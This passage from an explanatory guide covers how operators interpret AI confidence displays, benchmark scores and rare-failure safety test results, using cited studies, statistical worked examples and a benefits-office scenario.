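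The road managers also had no forecast of their own to weigh against the number. An operator usually has an opinion about the case and must decide how much the AI's score should change it.

### A count

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether counts communicate AI confidence better than percentages. The study recruited 50 people, mostly young and well educated, none with training in diagnosing skin cancer. Participants memorised five warning signs and then judged 15 images, three of which showed cancer. For each image, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer, without learning whether they were right. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images. Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI.

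Each participant saw one of four displays. The first showed no score, and the second showed the model's original percentage. The other two showed a recalibrated score, one as a percentage and the other as a count.

| Display | Cases where person and AI disagreed | Switching rose with the AI's confidence | Switched to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No score | 76 | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
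| Original percentage | 91 | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Recalibrated percentage | 105 | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Recalibrated count | 103 | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

People who saw counts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. With the other displays, the AI's confidence made no detectable difference to switching. Counts also prevented some false reassurance. When a participant and the AI made the same mistake, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points on average with no score, but fell by 2.5 points with counts. Participants did not report understanding the counts any better than the percentages.

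Yet people who saw counts followed wrong advice about as often as the others. The results for one image help to explain why. The AI called this cancer benign with an original confidence of 94%. Working alone, 43 of the 50 participants had recognised it, and those 43 cases are half of all the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. After participants saw the AI's answer, the share who were right fell from 86% to 46%. Someone who relied more on the AI when it was more confident would have been especially likely to make this mistake, and a clearer display can't help people reject a wrong answer that has a high score.

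Participants also rejected a lot of good advice. Across all four displays, they switched to the AI's answer in 53% of the cases where only the AI was right, and in 53% of the cases where only they were right. They were no better than chance at choosing when to follow the AI.

#### What the count said

The wording of the count is flawed. For an image that the AI called benign with a recalibrated confidence of 72%, the display read "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", and added that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The appendix defines "samples like this" as images with the same score. Because the AI gives the more likely label, it would call all 100 of those images benign, and 72 of them would actually be benign.

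| 100 images with a 72% score | According to the display's formula | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called benign, and benign | 52 | 72 |
| Called benign, but cancer | 20 | 28 |
| Called cancer, but benign | 20 | 0 |
| Called cancer, and cancer | 8 | 0 |
| Right answers | 60 | 72 |

The formula multiplies the confidence by itself (0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518, which the display rounded down to 51 in 100). This would be correct for an AI that chose its label at random, saying "benign" 72% of the time. A reader who divides 51 by 72 still gets about the right answer, 71%, but one who compares 51 with 100 will think the AI is barely better than a coin toss.

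The error may partly explain the main result, that people who saw counts responded more strongly to confidence. Their display exaggerated the differences. When the confidence falls from 85% to 72%, the last number on the display falls from 72 to 51, a drop of 21 instead of 13. A correct version would be "Of 100 images with this score, the AI calls all 100 benign, and 28 are cancer." The study did not test a sentence like this.

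#### How much the study can show

Each display had only 11 to 13 viewers, and all of them saw the same 15 images, so the 103 disagreements among people who saw counts are far from independent. Cao and colleagues tested each display separately and did not report a test comparing them. The contrast is large enough to take seriously, but it needs to be replicated with more people and images.

The finding that counts didn't reduce over-reliance is weaker still. It rests on 21 cases, so the margin of error on the 57% figure is about 21 percentage points. To reliably detect a fall from 50% to 35%, a study would need about 170 such cases per display. The results are compatible with counts helping a good deal, doing nothing or doing some harm.

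*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) tested whether adding a count to a percentage affected how 86 people responded to an AI that predicted heart disease. One group read that the AI was 90% or 65% confident. Another also read how often it had been right about similar people, such as 180 out of 200. Adding the count made no significant difference to how willing people were to accept the prediction. In both groups, a 90% score raised acceptance and a 65% score lowered it, so these participants responded to a percentage, unlike those of Cao and colleagues. This may be because they saw the score in a separate step, after the prediction and its explanation, which drew their attention to it.

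Counts did give people information that percentages left out. In the group that saw only counts, a record based on 200 people made participants more willing to accept the prediction, and one based on 20 made them less willing. A third group saw both formats and strongly preferred the count. However, the study measured people's willingness to accept a prediction, not whether they accepted the right ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, whose experiment Cao and colleagues cite, found that counts brought people's trust closer to the AI's confidence without making their decisions more accurate.

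Counts are still a sensible choice because they make the reference class explicit and can show how much evidence is behind a score. An office that adopts them should not expect the change of format alone to reduce wrong decisions.

### How people weigh the number

People may read a probability correctly and still give it the wrong weight. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated how much weight people give to stated probabilities when choosing between gambles. Their formula for possible gains is

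w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

| Stated probability | Weight in people's choices |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 91% |

If operators treat AI scores in the same way, they will underweight a well-calibrated 90%. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) adjusted the displayed scores to correct for this. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the model's predictions, but calibration with this adjustment did. People did not report trusting the adjusted model more. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, described by Cao and colleagues, people made more accurate final decisions when the AI overstated its confidence.

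The formula above implies that an office would have to display about 99% to get staff to treat an answer as 90% likely to be right. Staff who had learned to read scores correctly would then rely on the AI too much, and anyone who checked the scores against outcomes would find them false. An office can't adjust the display this way and also teach people what the numbers mean.

It is also unclear whether people distort AI accuracy in the way they distort gambles. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, stating any accuracy for the AI made people follow it more, even when the figure was 50%, which is no better than guessing. Those participants seem to have treated any stated accuracy as a recommendation. Teachers can address that mistake by asking learners, before they see the AI's accuracy, what accuracy they would get by guessing.

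### Words

Expressing confidence in words suits chatbots, which already answer in sentences, and people who dislike numbers. But readers disagree about what the words mean. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, helped write a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

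Even official definitions differ, and readers don't always follow them. "Likely" means 66–100% in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, 55–80% in American intelligence reports and 55–75% in British ones. In a study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that the public read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range next to the word made their interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions and more consistent across languages.

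A language model's wording may not reflect how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 301 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence score, which the researchers had calculated from the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers.

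People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' own confidence scores were. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation at three lengths and three levels of stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the wording matched the model's confidence score, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

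The size of the overestimate may not apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high on this set. The models are also old. But neither point explains why people were worse at identifying the wrong answers, or why length swayed them.

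An office that expresses confidence in words should have the software pick them from a fixed list, based on the calibrated score, and print the probability range each time, as in "probably eligible (70–85%)". Trainees should also practise with long, fluent answers that are wrong.

### A set of possible answers

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance. Suppose an assistant sorts letters into ten categories and gives each category a probability. The developer takes 1,000 letters whose categories are known and looks up the probability the assistant gave the correct category for each letter. If that probability was at least 8% for 900 of the letters, the assistant will list every category to which it gives 8% or more. On new letters of the same kind, the list will contain the right category about 90% of the time.

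The length of the list shows how uncertain the system is. A clear letter may get one category, and a confusing one five. The list is more useful to the operator than a warning alone, because she can look for the detail that separates two listed categories. But the 90% is an average over all letters. The right category could be in 97% of the short lists and only 75% of the long ones, and the operator can't tell this from the list she sees.

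Experiments have found that prediction sets help in some conditions. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) reported that people were more accurate with sets that varied in size than with sets of a fixed size, when both kinds contained the right answer equally often. In an image-labelling experiment by Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2024), prediction sets were no better than the AI's single best guess on easy images, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike those the AI had trained on, especially when the sets were small.

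Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested whether people should be free to ignore the list. In their study of 2,751 people, those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could give any answer. This makes sense if people reject good lists more often than they correct bad ones. But when the right answer is missing from the list, an operator who must choose from it is certain to be wrong. The restriction would also be hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers of high-risk systems can disregard or override the output.

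### The operator's own opinion

An operator who combines an AI's score with her own judgement naturally assumes that a case is more likely to be real when the score and her confidence are both higher. This can be false even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call the AI's confidence "aligned" with the person's when this assumption holds. They used an online card game with 703 participants to test how much alignment matters.

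Each round used a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of them, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. In one group, however, the game chose the 21 cards to be misleading at any given AI probability. If the pile had more red cards than that probability implied, participants tended to see more black ones. At the same AI probability, someone who felt surer of red was therefore more likely to be looking at a pile with fewer red cards.

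People in this group made worse use of the AI. When their first guess was not the best one, they ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points less often than people in the two well-aligned groups. The researchers then used data from 302 more people to recalibrate the AI's scores separately for different levels of participants' confidence. This improved results by only about 2 points.

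Real cases can mislead an operator in a similar way. If the assistant has already counted an applicant's irregular income against her, a caseworker who marks her down for the same reason counts it twice. The office can check for this by having caseworkers record how confident they are that each applicant is eligible before they see the score. Among applicants with the same score, those the caseworkers were more confident about should turn out to be eligible more often. If they don't, caseworkers should not use their own confidence to adjust the score.

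### Bands and action rules

A band merges many scores into one message. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with 149 American loan specialists who had an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications and decided whether to approve them, earning ten cents for each correct decision. Each made ten decisions with each of five displays.

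| Display | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's full score (0–100) | 70% |
| Application and whether the score is above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the score is above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the score is above 70 | 67% |

Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI's full score 82%. The specialists did best with a display that gave them less information than the full score. They also decided about 7% faster with it.

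This happened because the specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. Suppose the AI puts the chance of repayment at 58% and a specialist has doubts. If she sees the full score, she takes it as a weak recommendation and refuses the loan, although approving it is the better bet. If she sees only "above 50", which covers every score from 51 to 100, the recommendation seems stronger and she approves. Most specialists did approve when they thought repayment was more likely than not and refused otherwise, so their mistakes came from estimating the probability badly.

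A cut-off helps only if it is set at the right level. Cutting at 30 or 70 gave no improvement over showing no AI advice. The best cut-off was 50 only because the experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally. Many specialists would have chosen a higher one, which the researchers attribute to a habit of looking for clearly good applicants.

These results support a broader argument that operators should get an instruction instead of a number. The organisation can work out once how bad each mistake is and what the threshold for acting should be, and the software can apply it. In the benefits office, the recalibrated scores were 80%, 70% and 55%. If a wrong decision costs ten times as much as a check that would catch it, the caseworker should check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which here means every answer. If she saw percentages, she might accept the answers at 80%,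 but an instruction to check would prevent this mistake.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a similar result for visual puzzles. Students who saw the AI's probabilities and made the decision themselves were right 60.5% of the time. A simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer, would have been right 69.5% of the time. The researchers calculated the 69.5% afterwards from the students' answers, so it is an estimate and not a test of people following the rule.

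An instruction also has drawbacks. In the loan experiment, the AI had all the information the specialists had, so their judgement added nothing, but a caseworker may know something the assistant doesn't. Suppose she learns a fact that divides the odds of eligibility by ten. A score of 99% would fall to 91%, so she should still treat the applicant as eligible, but a score of 51% would fall to 9%, so she shouldn't. If her screen shows only "above 50", she can't tell these cases apart. The right instruction also depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how well calibrated the AI is. Both can change, and an operator who sees no number is less likely to notice when the instruction has become wrong.

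People may not accept the instruction either. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose a display at the end, 69 wanted the full score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message and 35 wanted no AI at all. People who see only an instruction also can't tell a reasonable false alarm from a bad system. In a 2015 version of the road-salting game, LeClerc and Joslyn gave every player advice on whether to salt, and also showed some players the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms had no significant effect.

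No display in the loan experiment combined the yes-or-no message with the score, so the experiment can't show whether adding the score would have undone the benefit. The weather results suggest that it wouldn't necessarily have done so. An office could put the action first and the reason after it: "Check income before accepting. Of 100 answers with this score, 20 are wrong." The caseworker can then follow the instruction without doing arithmetic, and she can use the number when she has information the assistant lacks.

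## Reading benchmark scores

The caseworker's purchasing file says that a new assistant scored 80% on a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 200 questions about benefit rules, and a rival assistant scored 84% on them. A reader might conclude that the rival is better, and that either assistant would get about four in five applications right. The scores alone support neither conclusion. A course can teach buyers to ask four questions, in this order:

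1. What is the score a percentage of?
2. How did the testers measure it?
3. How precise is it?
4. Which decision is it valid for?

The order saves work, because if two scores come from different tests or test setups, there is no point calculating whether the gap between them could be due to chance.

### A percentage of what

A benchmark's name often doesn't tell readers what the score is a percentage of, just as many people who hear "a 30% chance of rain" don't know what the 30% is a percentage of. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) traced a statement that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH". The score covered only the part labelled advanced maths in MATH-500, one of a family of tests that share the name.

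Readers also need to know what counted as a right answer. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About a fifth of the benchmarks gave partial credit, so a score of 80% on one of them may be an average mark rather than the share of questions answered correctly. Another fifth required answers in a set format. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), gives the example of a model that solves a logic puzzle but loses the mark because it formatted the answer wrongly.

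Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused questions from human exams, which can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

A buyer should also compare the score with the score expected from guessing, since 80% is more impressive on four-option questions than on yes-or-no questions.

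### Measured how

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test setup, which includes the instructions, tools and limits the testers gave it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quoting ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. If a rival scored 80% on the standard setup, a buyer who saw only Astra's 100% would think the rival was 20 points worse, even though it beat Astra by about 10 points on the same setup.

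Both of Astra's scores are correct. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one may be a better guide for a buyer who will use the model that way. A purchasing file should therefore record which setup produced the score and whether the office would get the same setup.

Organisations often publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. With 500 questions, chance accounts for about 3 points either way at most, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the organisations set up the test. In 52% of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than 5 points. That figure isn't adjusted for sampling error, so some of the differences on small benchmarks may be due to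 chance.

Readers usually can't find out what caused a difference between scores. Of about 50,000 results in the collection, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outside group had reported, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside groups gave about 17%.

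### How precisely

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the formula is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

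For 80% on 200 questions, this is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, which here is about 5.5 points. The assistant's score on the whole pool could plausibly be from 74.5% to 85.5%, a range that includes the rival's 84%.

A fairer check looks at the gap itself. If the two assistants had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

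√(2.8² + 2.6²) = 3.8 points

The margin would be 7.5 points, so the rival, which scored 4 points higher, could be anywhere from 3.5 points behind to 11.5 points ahead.

#### Comparing answers question by question

Both assistants answered the same 200 questions, however, so neither had an easier test. A table of their answers makes use of this:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
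| New assistant right | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| New assistant wrong | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

On 180 questions, the two were both right or both wrong, so only the other 20 help to separate them. The rival alone was right on 14 and the new assistant alone on 6. The gap is (14 − 6) ÷ 200, or 4 points, as before, but its standard error is now smaller:

√(((14 + 6) ÷ 200 − 0.04²) ÷ 200) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

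The margin falls from 7.5 points to 4.3, and the plausible range for the rival's lead is −0.3 to 8.3 points, which still includes zero. Learners can check the result with a coin. If the assistants were equally good, each of the 20 questions would be a coin toss, and 20 tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. The rival is probably better, but the evidence is weak. The test doesn't show that the assistants are equal either, because a lead of 8 points fits the results as well as a lead of zero.

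How much pairing helps depends on how often the models disagree. All three rows below have the same scores, 84% and 80%.

| Only the rival right | Only the new assistant right | Plausible range for the rival's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 26 | −3.6 to 11.6 |
| 14 | 6 | −0.3 to 8.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.3 to 6.7 |

In the top row, the questions that are difficult for one assistant are unrelated to those that are difficult for the other, so pairing gains nothing. In the bottom row, the rival does at least as well on every question, and 200 questions are enough to separate the two. You can't tell from the headline scores which row applies.

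A larger test would help. If the assistants kept disagreeing at the rate in the middle row, a test would need about 480 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points. In an example with somewhat different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 points requires about 970 questions.

Suppliers rarely provide a model's answer to each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should, and introduces a public collection of more than 10 million such answers. A buyer without this data can use the margin on a single score as a rough margin for a paired gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two margins are usually about the same. In this case the margin is 5.5 points, so a gap of 4 points is too small to rely on.

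### When these formulas fail

The standard formula is unreliable when a test has few questions. If a model gets all 20 questions right, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, as if the test had proved the model perfect. If it gets 19 right, the range runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in a real test with 20 questions. They also simulated thousands of tests and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% ranges contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19. For 160 out of 200, it gives nearly the same range as the standard formula, so the caseworker can still use the earlier calculation.

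Related questions widen the margin of error, even on large tests. Suppose the 200 questions come in groups of five, each group about one document. If an assistant gets all five right when it understands the document and all five wrong when it doesn't, the test gives only 40 independent results. The margin of error on a score of 80% is then 12.4 points instead of 5.5. Real tests are usually less extreme, but Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the simple one, which treats every question as independent. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice the simple one. A buyer should ask how many separate documents, cases or problems the questions come from.

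Treating repeated runs as extra questions makes a benchmark score look more precise than it is. Testers often run a benchmark several times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing benchmarks, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If testers run the 200 questions five times and treat the results as 1,000 questions, the margin of error appears to shrink to 2.5 points. But they still have only 200 questions, and those may be unusually easy or hard.

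The uncertainty has two sources, which add up:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from changing answers

Running a test again and averaging the scores reduces only the variance that comes from the model changing its answers between runs. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. On 200 such questions, the margin of error is 6.9 points with one run and 4.9 with the average of four, and no number of runs would bring it below 4.0. The spread between runs leaves out the variance from the choice of questions, so it works as a margin of error only for someone who cares about those exact questions, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public.

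Averaging several runs is still worthwhile, especially when combined with pairing. For a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the two together reduce the smallest detectable gap between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4 points.

Some benchmarks use an AI model to mark the answers, and a different model or different marking instructions would give a different score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the full uncertainty was two to three times what the usual formula gave. Adding questions makes the understatement worse, because it shrinks the stated margin of error but not the error from the marker.

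Most operators don't need to learn all these corrections. They can learn to calculate the simple margin and treat it as a minimum, then ask the supplier about groups of questions, repeated runs and AI markers.

### Valid for which decision

A precise score can still be irrelevant to the buyer's decision. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford guide for policymakers by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The guide applies this to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score about 65%.

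| Claim about a model with a high GPQA score | Does the score support it? |
| --- | --- |
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only with more evidence, such as other subjects and open questions |
| It can reason at graduate level in general | Largely not |

The researchers call their ratings subjective, and others might draw the lines elsewhere. But the score is the same in every row and only the claim changes, so the exercise teaches readers to judge how well a score supports a claim, which statistics can't teach. The benefits office can do the same exercise with its 80% score. The supplier claims that the assistant can advise caseworkers on who qualifies for housing support, but the benchmark tested whether it could answer questions about the rules. Applications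 also have missing payslips, contradictory dates and unusual households, which the benchmark didn't test.

Benchmark developers often provide little help with interpreting scores. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but experts disagree about almost half of those definitions, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53% came with evidence that the test measured the intended ability, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

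The 16% means that readers usually have to work out the margin of error themselves. The other comparisons weren't necessarily wrong, since a gap of 30 points on 5,000 questions needs no test. The review covered papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, so practice may have improved since. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so figures that depend on judgment, such as the share of contested definitions, are approximate.

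The best evidence for the office would come from its own cases. It could run both assistants on 200 past applications with known outcomes, in the setup it intends to use, and compare the answers question by question. The margins of error would be as wide as before, but the scores would measure performance on the office's own applications.

### A worked case: METR's time horizon

All four questions apply to a well-known measure that is not itself a percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how difficult a task an AI agent can complete, using the time that the task takes a skilled person. METR is an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid professionals to do the task and recorded how long they took. An AI agent then attempts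 each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the chance is 1 ÷ 2, so the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The slope determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a task a tenth as long as the horizon and a 20% chance on a task ten times as long as the horizon. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6, since its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

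#### Half the tasks or half the attempts

A reader could take a "50% time horizon" to mean that the agent reliably completes half of all tasks of that length, or that it has an even chance on each. METR says the truth is in between. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

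The difference matters when an operator is deciding whether to retry a failed task. If every attempt had an even chance, the agent would succeed at least once 75% of the time in two attempts and 97% of the time in five. But on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed, retrying would not help.

#### What the horizon doesn't mean

One of the original study's main authors wrote a list for METR of common misreadings. The table combines several of them with answers from METR's main page.

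| Misreading of a 5-hour horizon | Correct reading |
| --- | --- |
| The AI can work alone for 5 hours | It has an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person 5 hours, and it usually works faster |
| It can do any kind of work that takes 5 hours | The tasks are mostly technical, and horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter |
| It can replace an experienced employee for 5 hours | The people timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire |
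| Staff can delegate any task under 5 hours | Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more |
| A 10-hour horizon would automate twice as much | The remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix |

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks.

A benefits office would want to know the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time, but METR doesn't publish that figure. By one estimate, measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If mistakes in the tasks made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

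#### How precise it is

METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own tasks and refitting the curve each time. The list's author admits having "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

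This interval covers the choice of tasks, the largest source of uncertainty, but not every decision in the analysis. METR later tried other reasonable choices for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the public tasks cut its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Fitting other curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though this estimate is very uncertain. Most of the results stayed inside the published intervals.

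One result from the same analysis makes a good exercise. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it was steeper and dropped to 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but a reader who saw only the 50% figure would have thought the model had got worse.

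On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list of horizons and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite has few tasks that long and none longer than 30 hours, so for the strongest models the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on results. At that point METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and all of these models now have successors. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, so a buyer shouldn't treat the longest horizon on it as the current limit.

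#### What it is valid for

The list's author still defends the long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every six or seven months. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in one model's figure matters little to the trend. Time horizons are therefore reasonable evidence of how fast AI is improving at technical tasks, but they are poor evidence for choosing between two leading models, and they don't show whether an office should give an agent a particular job.

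### How practitioners and policy staff read scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. All of them used scores to compare models. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. Academic researchers were mostly satisfied if a new model beat the old one. People who worked on products or policy also had to know whether the better model was good enough, which they could seldom learn from benchmarks.

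One engineer, who built benchmarks for particular industries, asked whether a firm should rely on models that score 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark or wait until they reach 95% or 99%. The engineer also asked whether the models are already doing very well if people score 60%. To decide, the firm needs to know how people perform on the same questions and how much harm a wrong answer would do, and a margin of error doesn't provide either. Many of the interviewees dealt with the problem by writing their own tests or having people try out the model.

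Most of the 19 participants were specialists, and only three worked in policy. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, recommendations and social media. Purchasing staff with no technical background may read scores quite differently.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people between February and April 2026, although part of the paper gives the number as ten. The interviewees included government agency staff, a policy assistant to a European politician and engineers who test models. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat a test. The policy interviewees wanted clear conclusions in plain language and wanted to know whether a score came from the developer or from someone independent.

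The project's website therefore shows each result in two ways. The research view lists the missing settings. The summary view, intended for regulators and other non-technical readers, instead shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also has short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main weakness and who it is for. These notes give a buyer much of what they need to answer the first, second and fourth questions, but the website's check for conflicting scores ignores sampling error. The researchers also warn that developers may present a fully documented test as a good one, even though a bad test can be fully documented.

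The interviewees generally liked the cards, and one said they saved a great deal of time. But the researchers only asked for opinions of the tool and did not ask what people understood from it. None of these studies tested whether lay readers understand benchmark scores, and it is unclear whether any experiment has. The case for teaching the four questions is based on the statistics and on experiments with other kinds of percentages.

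## Reading safety test results and rare failures

In the caseworker's safety report, the new assistant leaked personal data in 2% of test conversations. Suppose the supplier fixes the fault, runs 300 new test conversations and finds no leaks. That result is far from enough to show that the assistant no longer leaks data.

### The rule of three

If the assistant leaks data in a share p of conversations, the chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and statisticians usually draw the line where its chance falls to 5%:

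(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials with no failures, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. At that rate, a million conversations would include 10,000 leaks.

| True leak rate | Chance of no leaks in 300 trials | Leaks in a million conversations |
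| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 20,000 |

The clean result is good evidence that the supplier has improved on the old 2%, but it is hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because three out of four such tests would find no failures at that rate. The 1% is roughly the highest rate that still fits the result, not a best guess, and the true rate could be zero.

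If some trials fail, a larger number replaces the 3, such as 4.7 for one failure or 6.3 for two. A single leak in 300 conversations would therefore raise the limit to 1.6%. The supplier can also use the rule to plan a test. To show that leaks happen less than once in 10,000 conversations, it would need 30,000 conversations without a leak.

### What the rule assumes

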